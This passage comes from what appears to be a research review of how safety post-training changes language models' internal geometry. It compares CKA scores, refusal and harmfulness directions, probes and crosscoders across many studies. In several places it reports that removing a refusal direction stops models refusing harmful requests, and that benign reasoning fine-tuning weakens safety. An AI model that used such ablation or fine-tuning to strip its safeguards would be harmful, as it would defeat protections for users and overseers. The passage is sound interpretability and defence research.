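The similarity scores understate how much behaviour changed. Reinforcement learning raised the share of held-out mathematics problems that the LLaMA model solved from 43.1% to 64.6%, although no layer scored below 0.9996. The effect also depended on which model the training started from. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Granite's base model, the parameters changed by about as much, but the model still solved almost no hard competition problems.

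Reinforcement learning for safety may well leave geometry unchanged too, but these prompts are a poor test of that. None were chosen to be harmful, so a gate that opens only above some threshold of harmfulness would have stayed shut for nearly all of them.

Averaging over token positions also shrinks the measured effect of a gate that acts at only one position. In the earlier four-prompt example, a gate that added 2 to an unused axis lowered CKA by 0.006. If the gate acts only on the last of ten tokens, and the topic and harmfulness values are the same at every token, the averaged activation shifts by 0.2 instead of 2. The drop in CKA in this example grows roughly with the fourth power of the shift, so it would be about 0.0000006, ten thousand times smaller.

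Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong stage to examine, because supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the fall in unsafe answers in the OLMo 3 models that Latif and colleagues tested.

### Does the training method decide?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, the preference method, under matched conditions. They trained copies of the base Llama-3.1-8B to be either more or less sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whatever the user believes, and other copies to repeat themselves either more or less often. For each behaviour, they picked out the few dozen internal units that best predicted it, rather than scoring whole layers, and found the main directions along which those units varied. They then measured how much the space spanned by those directions before training overlapped with the space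 after training. An overlap of 1 means the space did not turn, and 0 means it ended up at right angles to where it began.

Overlap with the base model averaged 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning, with average angles of about 8° and 25°. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not restore the base model's space. Wang and colleagues conclude that imitation training tends to reshape the geometry of a behaviour, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry.

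Their behavioural results weaken that conclusion, because DPO seems to have changed behaviour very little. On one of the two sycophancy scores, the copies that DPO trained in opposite directions ended at 0.370 and 0.342, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning ended at 0.886 and 0.442. A method that hardly changes what a model does will naturally preserve its geometry. A fairer comparison would stop each training run once it had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

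Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for DPO in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They applied six preference methods to three small instruction-tuned models and fitted linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO made the two kinds of answer harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, while PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, left them about as separable as before. Some distortion of geometry is just a sign that training went wrong. ORPO, another of the six methods, also reduced separability, but it damaged the Llama model so badly that the model's average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12.

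Sinha and colleagues used general preference data, different starting models and a different measure, so the two results for DPO don't strictly contradict each other. But given both results, we can't safely say that preference training in general preserves representations. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed Llama-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and also found a distinct geometric change at each stage.

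### Base models and their released assistants

The closest thing to a direct test is *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which compared the released base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read short passages about people feeling one of 21 emotions, including "neutral". For each emotion, Jeong averaged the last-token activations at the layer where that model separated the emotions best, then used RSA to compare the resulting tables of distances between emotions.

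In five of the six families, the correlation between base and instruction-tuned versions was at least 0.92, and in Mistral 7B it was 0.985. This is good evidence that ordinary post-training, which includes some safety training, leaves the arrangement of emotions nearly intact. But RSA scores were high for almost any pair of models. Among the same five families, unrelated models correlated at 0.74 or more, and Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 reached 0.92. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.81, although they fell at opposite ends of Jeong's tests of compliance. If two models can differ that much in compliance while representing emotions similarly, we can infer little about refusal from a high score on emotions.

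The exception was Gemma-3 1B, where post-training appeared to reorganize the model's geometry. Jeong suggests that post-training restructures only representations that are still immature, but one model is weak evidence for this. Jeong also considers cosine-based RSA unreliable when anisotropy, a measure of how closely activations point in the same direction, is above 0.95. It is 0.997 in the Gemma base model and 0.982 in the instruction-tuned version, so the apparent reorganization could be mostly a failure of the measurement.

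*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) includes harmful prompts and reports CKA and RSA for each layer, but it compares safety-trained Qwen and Llama models with versions whose safeguards the researchers had removed.

### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

A score on one set of prompts mixes the effect of safety with general drift. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, separate them with a ratio:

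r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

A ratio of 2 means that training disturbed the geometry of the harmful prompts twice as much.

They started from Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which already refused most harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on 10,000 examples of written-out reasoning, largely mathematics and code. The data contained nothing harmful. Even so, the share of harmful requests that the 3B model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and for the 7B model from 13.3% to 25.3%. The study therefore shows safety training partly coming undone. The researchers computed the ratio at the last token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. These are some of the 36 layers of the 3B model, numbered from 0:

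| Layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 30 | 0.593 | 0.668 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |

The ratio peaks at 1.45 to 2.27 in layers 20 to 26. In the 7B model, it peaks at 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. In the last layers of the 3B model, the geometry changed greatly, but by about the same amount for both kinds of prompt.

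The ratio at layer 6 is nearly as high as at layer 23. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise because the ratio there divides one tiny number by another. At layer 6, the distances are about 0.024 for harmful prompts and 0.011 for harmless ones. Increasing the harmless distance by just 0.005 would lower the ratio to 1.5, while the same change at layer 23 would lower it only from 2.27 to about 2.1. The size of the early ratios is therefore unreliable, but they may not be pure noise, since the ratio is above 1 in every layer from 2 to 11. These are not ten independent results, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, but a small, consistent difference between the two sets of prompts would produce the same pattern.

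The harmful prompts quite likely resemble one another more than the harmless ones do, because they come from ten categories of misuse, while the harmless ones are general instructions of every sort. If so, the same movement disturbs the harmful prompts' geometry more, and the ratio exceeds 1 even if training did nothing specific to safety. This can't explain the whole profile, since the ratio drops to between 0.70 and 0.91 in the last seven layers of the 7B model, but 1 may not be the right neutral value. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model, which stayed safe, and its ratios would make a useful baseline.

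Each CKA score also uses prompts of only one kind, and centring removes any shift those prompts share. The ratio would therefore not detect a gate that had weakened equally for every harmful request. A peak in the ratio shows that harmful requests moved relative to one another, perhaps because the gate weakened for only some of them.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also fitted linear probes. After fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 98% accuracy. A second probe predicted whether the model would refuse or comply with a harmful request. In the peak layers of the original models, it was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, but after fine-tuning it was not at any layer. They conclude that the models still encode whether a prompt is harmful but no longer refuse on that basis, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' findings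 after other benign fine-tuning.

The refusal probe may also have failed because the fine-tuned 3B model's written reasoning now determines whether it refuses, and that reasoning comes after the token the probe reads. Nearly half of the model's responses to harmful requests began with a written chain of reasoning, and 41.7% of those responses were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest.

The most useful test of the ratio is whether it identifies layers where an intervention works. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along the direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the 7B model, penalizing only the five peak layers cut the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 25.3% to 11.3%. Adding the next four layers, three of which had ratios below 1, raised it to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalizing the seven peak layers barely helped (18.7%). Safety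 returned to its original level only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32, and six of those layers had ratios of just 1.09 to 1.22. So the peak was a good guide to where to intervene in the 7B model but a poor one in the 3B model. This loss of safety did not appear in the 14B model or in the Gemma and Ministral models they tried, so the test covers only two models from a single family.

### The layers that change and the layers that matter

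The 3B result fits a broader finding by Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They then separately measured how much each layer had changed and how much it contributed to performing the task.

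To measure change, they compared attention patterns before and after training, checked how well they could decode the right answer from each layer, and computed CKA on the activations of individual tokens. To measure importance they used edge attribution patching, which scores every connection between two components of a model. The researcher runs the model on a normal input and on a corrupted copy with the crucial words masked. For each connection, the method takes the difference that the corruption makes to the signal and multiplies it by the gradient of the model's score for the right answer:

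importance = | average of (gradient · change in signal) |.

Each connection's score estimates how much worse the answer would be if the corrupted signal replaced the normal one, without requiring a separate run for every connection. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores by layer.

The method is an approximation, so they also checked it with real replacements. Corrupting the top 400 connections cut performance by 79% to 86% across the model and task pairs they tested, while corrupting 400 random ones cut it by 44% to 67%. Keeping only the top 400 preserved at least 90% of performance. The selected connections therefore matter more than random ones, though corrupting random ones also does considerable harm.

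Importance was concentrated in a few layers, mostly not the ones that had changed most. The biggest changes measured by CKA were in roughly the last tenth of each network, where scores fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. Changes in attention were spread more evenly across layers and were also only weakly related to importance.

The residual stream carries early changes forward, so a small edit in layer 8 can cause a large difference in layer 30. A late layer can therefore score as heavily changed even though training did little there. Training may also leave an important component alone because it already worked. For example, a base model has components that distinguish praise from complaint, and a sentiment classifier can use them unchanged.

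The second of these reasons also limits the finding. Li and colleagues measured which components matter for the task, but for safety training we want to know which components account for the difference between the two models. Those could still be the ones that changed most. Their result therefore means we can't assume that large changes are important, or that a layer with a score of 0.999 can be ignored, but it doesn't show that large changes are unimportant.

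In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matched model without that training, then counted the modified model's refusals. One pair was a reasoning model and a version of it further trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and the other was built on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested on up to 30 prompts per benchmark, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and its counterpart complied.

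Copying the weights of the feed-forward parts, which process each token position separately, restored far more refusals than copying the attention weights. On the AdvBench benchmark, the reasoning model refused 27 of 30 requests with the copied feed-forward weights and 10 with the copied attention weights. For the Llama pair, the counts were 17 and 0. Six searches added feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that helped most, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six.

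Those layers lie about a third of the way up, well before the final layers where CKA usually falls most. Someone using whole-layer drift to locate refusal could easily have started in the wrong place. The location is less clear-cut than the six-out-of-six result suggests. In the reasoning pair, copying the second half of the network restored more AdvBench refusals than copying the first half (18 against 10), and in five of the six searches, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. The blocks interact, so ranking them individually doesn't fully capture their effect on refusal.

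### What a high score supports

High CKA similarity is evidence against the strongest form of reshaping, in which training rearranges thousands of requests along the directions of greatest variance. That would have lowered CKA, which did fall during mid-training.

A high CKA score between a layer before and after training can't show that training added a gate. In the four-prompt example, adding a gate and erasing the harmfulness axis gave the same high score, and a model in which training had changed nothing relevant would score at least as high.

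*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) provides an example, although it compares instructions rather than training. In 14 models, it compared the layer-by-layer CKA profile of prompts that impose safety restrictions with that of a prompt telling the model it has none. The two profiles correlated at 0.987 to 1.000. The paper calls the two kinds of instruction "computationally indistinguishable" at the level of layer-wise representations, and takes this as consistent with refusal depending on a single direction. But CKA measures the amount of change and not its direction, which is what matters for safety, so a push towards refusal and an equal push away from it can produce the same profile.

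Low similarity does not prove reshaping either. In the last layer of Zhu and colleagues' 3B model, CKA fell below 0.5 on both kinds of prompt, yet the probe for harmfulness was as accurate after fine-tuning as before. The probe's task was easy, because prompts about misuse differ from general instructions in topic as well as in harm. Still, the result shows that a layer's CKA can fall below 0.5 while the layer continues to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is the only distinction a gate would need.

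## Comparing the directions for truth, harmfulness and refusal

A whole-layer score such as CKA adds up changes along every direction in which activations vary, while safety may depend on only one or two. Researchers can instead find the direction that represents a single property, such as whether a request is harmful, and check whether it plays the same role after training. The direction for truth clearly does. For refusal, two studies that used some of the same models reached nearly opposite conclusions, which are hard to reconcile mostly because of how each study estimated the direction.

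### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual estimate is a difference in means. The researcher runs a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages each set's activations at one layer and token position, and subtracts:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

What the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving all the differences between them, including topic and tone if the researcher hasn't matched them.

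Cosine similarity is the simplest way to compare the vectors from a base model and its fine-tuned version. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore far above chance, even though the two directions are 66° apart.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, but not whether they function the same way. Researchers test function by taking a direction from one model and using it in the other. They can use it as a probe and measure how well it classifies the second model's activations. They can also add it to the activations while the second model processes harmless requests to see whether the model starts refusing, or remove the activations' component along it during harmful requests to see whether the model stops refusing. In each test, they compare the result with that of the second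 model's own direction.

### One refusal direction or several

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at many layers and positions, and kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate requests. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

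This shows that one direction is enough to control refusal, but a model could have others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by directly optimizing their effect on refusal, and found cones of them. Each cone consists of all the weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors, with no negative weights, and every direction inside it controls refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because removing one can change how strongly later layers express another.

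The optimized directions also had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. So the difference in means seems to include components that have little to do with refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of requests, harmful or not. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For instance, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals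 that stressed it wasn't human.

Removing a direction computed from one category usually stopped only a minority of the refusals in a mixed set of requests, whereas removing one computed from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of them, depending on the model. Two vectors with a modest cosine similarity can therefore have nearly the same effect when added but quite different effects when removed.

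### What survived post-training

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on four properties, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, they tested a released instruct model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers used activation patching to find where the models store factual knowledge. This method replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. One run contained a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the other contained a matching false statement about Seattle. The researchers copied activations from the true run into the false one, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". This showed which layers and token positions mattered in each model.

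The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version correlated at 0.98 or above on all seven datasets. The correlation is this high partly because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero, which left a few high values at the subject, the object and the last token. Any model that answers from the names would probably have high values there. Individual places still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps are good evidence that training didn't move the knowledge elsewhere, but weak evidence of how each place encodes it.

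Patching activations from one model into the other tests whether the two models share an encoding. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the trained model, but activations from the trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations still work after training and that training also develops new ones. The trained model's layers can evidently still use the base model's activations, which the strongest form of the reshaping hypothesis would not predict.

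Du and colleagues computed the truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The directions from the base, fine-tuned and instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. They also used each direction as a probe, fitting it on five datasets and testing it on a sixth. On the instruct model's activations, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the instruct model's own probe. On the fine-tuned model's activations, it was between 0.4 points less accurate and 2.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own probe.

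Intervening with the truth direction also changed the model's answers. Du and colleagues scored each intervention by how far it moved the answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a fraction of the possible distance. On the instruct model, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the instruct model's own direction. The results for Mistral were similar.

They also examined whether trained models' overconfidence comes from entropy neurons, which change how sure a model is without changing its preferred answer. In every pair of models, at least eight of the ten entropy neurons they identified were the same before and after training, so these neurons are probably not the cause.

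Unlike the directions for truth and harmfulness, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions of the two trained models, and it transferred poorly. The table gives the share of requests that each Llama model refused.

| Model and test | No intervention | Model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, added on harmless requests | 1% | 59% | same as own |
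| Fine-tuned, added on harmless requests | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct, added on harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Base, removed on harmful requests | 21% | 17% | same as own |
| Fine-tuned, removed on harmful requests | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct, removed on harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Their addition results support this, because adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless requests to 59% in the base model but only to 8% in the instruct model. Removing that direction failed to stop refusals in the trained models, but this is weaker evidence because removing it had little effect even in the base model, where refusals fell only from 21% to 17%.

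The 85% on the fine-tuned model is odd because it exceeds the vector's effect on the model it came from. Du and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model refuses more readily, and that preference optimization reduced this tendency in the instruct model. They can't test the second suggestion with their data, because the fine-tuned model comes from a separate project, Tülu 3. It shares a base model with Meta's instruct model but isn't an earlier stage of it.

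In the same study, adding the Tülu model's refusal direction to the instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction cut its refusals of harmful ones from 98% to 36%. Two separate training efforts, starting from the same base model, had therefore arrived at partly interchangeable directions. This would be surprising if each had built its refusal mechanism from nothing. It suggests that something in the base model made that direction a likely result of training, perhaps because the later layers already turned it into words of refusal.

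Results in two other model families were mixed. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% that remained after removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer, which seems harsh, although adding the base direction did work less well, producing 27% refusals compared with 68% for the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%, while removing the chat model's own direction eliminated them, so Gemma is better evidence that fine-tuning changed the refusal direction.

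### Chat directions in base models

Transfer from the chat model to the base model works much better than the reverse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model made it refuse more, and removing that direction almost eliminated its refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that in these two families, chat training strengthens a mechanism that pretraining already produced.

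Arditi and colleagues had found a hint of this. In four base models, activations on harmful requests aligned fairly strongly with the chat model's refusal direction, and activations on harmless requests did not. But this direction comes from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so the result might show only that base models distinguish the two. The interventions are stronger evidence because they change what the base model writes.

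How widely the finding applies depends on what counts as a base model. Qwen and Gemma both came out after ChatGPT, and their pretraining text may contain its refusals. A commenter on the post noted that the pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model tested, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Refusal rates also depend on the prompt. In a follow-up check in the comments, Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare "User" and "Assistant" template and 100% with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant.

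The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but often by claiming that it did not understand or could not help. Adding the refusal direction induced refusals in this model too, but removing the direction did not stop it from refusing. So the model with the cleanest pretraining data gives the weakest support for a shared mechanism. It was also the least capable of the three, which may explain some of the difference.

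Both studies include Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, so the choice of models doesn't explain why their results differ. A small change to the four-prompt example shows how both results could be right. Suppose axis 2 still tracks harmfulness, and both models refuse a request when its value on axis 3 exceeds 1. Harmless requests have a value of 0 on axis 3. Harmful ones average 0.4 in the base model, which seldom refuses, and 4 in the trained model. The differences in means are then (0, 2, 0.4) and (0, 2, 4), and the cosine between them is 0.61.

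Adding the trained model's vector to the base model raises a harmless request by 4 on axis 3, so the base model refuses. Adding the base model's vector to the trained model raises it by only 0.4, which isn't enough to cause a refusal. Removing the base model's direction from the trained model's activations also has little effect. It lowers a typical harmful request from 4 to about 3.7 on axis 3, still well above the threshold for refusal, whereas removing the trained model's own direction lowers it to 0.4.

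Transfer therefore works only from the trained model to the base model, even though both models use the same axis for refusal and training only moved harmful requests further along it. A fine-tuned model with a threshold of 0.3 would start refusing harmless requests when given the base model's vector, as the Tülu model did.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In the example, the base model's vector consists mostly of harmfulness, with little refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that instruct models represent the two separately. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the end of the chat template, a few tokens later.

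The model's mistakes help separate harmfulness from refusal, because in these cases it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests lay closer to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they lay closer to those for other accepted requests. Activations for refused harmless requests likewise lay closer to those for other harmless requests at the earlier position and other refused requests at the later one. Activations thus group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the template. Cao and colleagues found a matching split between the two positions in models whose refusals had weakened.

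The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse, so ordinary refusal tests can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the request was to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

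The first result is strong evidence, because a vector that only triggered refusal would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second is weaker, because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, and adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was to make a bomb. The refusal direction could have raised the model's estimate of harm while pushing its wording towards "No", and this test would not detect it. When a reader of the post raised a related objection, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting the words of refusal.

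Zhao and colleagues also report that the internal judgment of harmfulness survived fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions too, and proposes training that links them so that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) can't suppress refusal as easily. These findings fit gating, but Zhao and colleagues studied only instruct models, so their results don't show whether the separation existed before training.

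### What a low similarity can mean

The gap between the two positions could also explain the low cosine that Du and colleagues found. They chose the best layer and token position for each model separately. All three Llama directions came from layer 11, but the base model's came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, the fine-tuned model's from the second-to-last, and the instruct model's from the last. The base model's prompt has only a short "Assistant:" line after the request, so the fourth-to-last token is probably at or near the end of the request. If so, they may have compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction, and those can have a cosine of 0.1 even within a single model.

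The refusal prompts also differed in format, since each trained model received them in its own chat template and the base model received them in an improvised one. For truth, all the models received the same plain statements. Formatting may therefore explain part of the contrast between truth and refusal. Nakamura found that it can make the effect of training look more complex than it is.

Sampling error also lowers cosines. Suppose the true difference between the two averages has length D, and individual prompts scatter around their own average with total variance s². With n prompts of each kind, two estimates from separate sets of prompts should have a cosine of about

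D² / (D² + 2s²/n).

With s = 5 and n = 128 (the number Du and colleagues used), repeated estimates have a cosine of 0.72 if D is 1 in the trained model, and 0.19 if D is only 0.3 in the base model. If their errors were independent, estimates from the two models would then have a cosine of just 0.37, even with identical true directions. Dividing 0.37 by √(0.72 × 0.19) removes the effect of the noise and gives about 1.

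Nguyen and colleagues compare base and post-trained refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They also report how similar each direction stays when they resample the prompts, which makes this kind of check possible. Random error may well be small, because harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart even in base models. If so, the more serious problem is that a direction estimated from a base model that rarely refuses may represent something other than refusal, even if the estimate is precise.

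A rotation of the whole layer seems unlikely because it would also have turned the truth direction, which survived in layer 12 of the same Llama models without any fitted map. A rotation of only the subspace that carries refusal is still possible, and an alignment test could detect it.

The researcher applies a frozen Procrustes rotation, fitted on neutral text, to the base model's refusal direction, then checks whether the cosine rises and whether the rotated direction now works in the trained model. Bosco and Srinivasan explain that the map should be a rotation because a more flexible linear map can construct the receiving model's refusal direction out of unrelated material, while a rotation can only turn what is already there. They also send a random direction through the same map as a control, since almost any large change to a model's activations can disturb it.

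Combined with repeated estimates and transfer in the opposite direction, this would separate four explanations:

| Explanation | Repeated estimates in the base model | After the rotation fitted on neutral text | Trained model's direction in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate | Disagree | Uninformative | May work |
| Direction rotated along with ordinary text | Agree | Cosine rises and transfer works | Works once rotated back |
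| Existing direction used more strongly | Agree | Cosine changes little | Works without rotation |
| New direction | Agree | Cosine stays low | Has little effect, rotated or not |

The last column can mislead because training could create a new direction that the inherited later layers happen to turn into a refusal. Adding that direction to the base model would then cause refusals even though the base model had never used it. Removing the direction from the base model is a better test, since this changes nothing unless the base model was already using it.

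For Gemma 2 9B, the results best fit the explanation that training made the model use a direction more strongly. Du and colleagues took both refusal directions from the same layer and the last token, so mismatched positions cannot explain why the base direction failed in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues found that the chat direction induced and stopped refusals in the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the question is still open because the directions came from different positions and removing the base direction from the base model had little effect.

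### The directions along which training moved the model

Comparing two separately estimated directions adds the errors of both. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, analyse the change itself. They record each prompt's activation x before safety fine-tuning and y after it, then find the matrix W and constant vector b that minimize

average ‖y − (Wx + b)‖².

If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the input. Its singular value decomposition splits the change into pairs of input and output directions. In each pair, the input direction determines the size of the shift, and the activation moves along the output direction. Pan and colleagues call the span of these shifts the safety residual space and study its leading input directions.

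In the original four-prompt example, the gate adds 1 plus the harmfulness value to axis 3, which is 2 when harmfulness is 1 and 0 when it is −1. The constant 1 goes into b, and W − I has a single non-zero entry, which takes its input from axis 2 and writes to axis 3. A gate thus produces a rank-one change, meaning that one input direction and one output direction describe it fully. Erasing the harmfulness axis also produces a rank-one change, but with axis 2 as both input and output. To tell whether a low-rank change looks like a gate, we therefore have to check which input direction is paired with which output direction.

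Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DPO, with harmless requests as half of the data. The average harmfulness score of its responses to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. In the first ten layers, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the variation in the shift after supervised fine-tuning. The number of directions needed to account for that much variation then rose, peaked around layer 20, and returned to one in the last layer. With DPO, the number kept rising until the last layer.

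The leading component predicted refusal accurately in the later layers, while smaller components responded to particular features of a prompt. One in layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and removing another weakened the model's response to one type of jailbreak. In early layers, an ordinary refusal direction predicted refusal better than the leading component did, yet it was almost perpendicular to every component Pan and colleagues examined. They infer that the ordinary direction blends many safety features, which agrees with the evidence for multiple refusal directions.

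Gating predicts a small number of directions, but the model had already been through Meta's safety training, so the experiment shows how it learned to recognise disguised requests, not how it first learned to refuse. Pan and colleagues note that features the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, may need no update and so may not appear in the space.

They also argue that every direction in the space must serve the training objective, because training would not otherwise have produced it. The proof assumes that training has converged, but these runs made only one pass through the data. A benign fine-tune of the same size would show how many of the smaller directions are general drift. They fitted W on the safety training data, so it doesn't show whether activations on ordinary text also moved. If gating is right, those activations should barely have moved, and the same before-and-after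 recordings on web text could test this.

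## Dictionaries of features shared by two models

To compare refusal directions, researchers must decide in advance to look for refusal and choose prompts that bring it out. Dictionary methods don't require either choice. They break a model's activations into thousands of features, and researchers then look for features that only one model has. This should directly test whether training creates new features, although the way researchers fit the dictionary can also make a feature look new.

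### From one model's dictionary to two

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ.

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and fⱼ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. An encoder computes the strengths from h, and a decoder holds the directions. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has coordinates, so features that the model stores in superposition can each have their own entry.

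A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, fits one dictionary to two models. Both models read the same text, and the encoder takes in both activations at a given layer and token to produce a single set of strengths:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ^base · h^base + eⱼ^chat · h^chat + bⱼ).

Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the shared strengths:

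h^base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^base and h^chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ^chat, plus a constant for each.

Because the strengths are the same for both models, any difference between the models has to show up in the decoders or in the reconstruction error. If only the chat model uses a feature, the feature's base decoder vector should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

Δⱼ = ½ [(‖dⱼ^chat‖ − ‖dⱼ^base‖) / max(‖dⱼ^chat‖, ‖dⱼ^base‖) + 1].

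It is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in the chat model.

Like the shared response model for brains, a crosscoder learns a common code and a separate map for each individual. But it has far more features than the activations have coordinates, and it uses only a few features at a time, so it has room for a feature that matters to only one model.

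In the four-prompt example, suppose one feature responds to harmful requests. Its decoder vector is (0, 1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1, 2) in the child, where the gate also writes to axis 3. The lengths are 1 and √5, so the relative norm is 0.78, which is neither clearly shared nor clearly specific to the child. The crosscoder could instead learn a shared harmfulness feature and a separate gate feature, but the original training penalty, which sums the decoder lengths of all active features, would then be 4 instead of 3.24. The crosscoder can therefore represent a gate whose output is proportional to harmfulness as part of an existing feature, and the clearest sign of this is the 63° angle between that feature's two decoder vectors. A gate with a threshold is more likely to get its own feature, because its output is no longer proportional to harmfulness.

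If the harmfulness axis were erased, the feature's decoder vector in the child would be zero, so its relative norm would be 0. This would distinguish erasure from the gate, which was not possible with CKA.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

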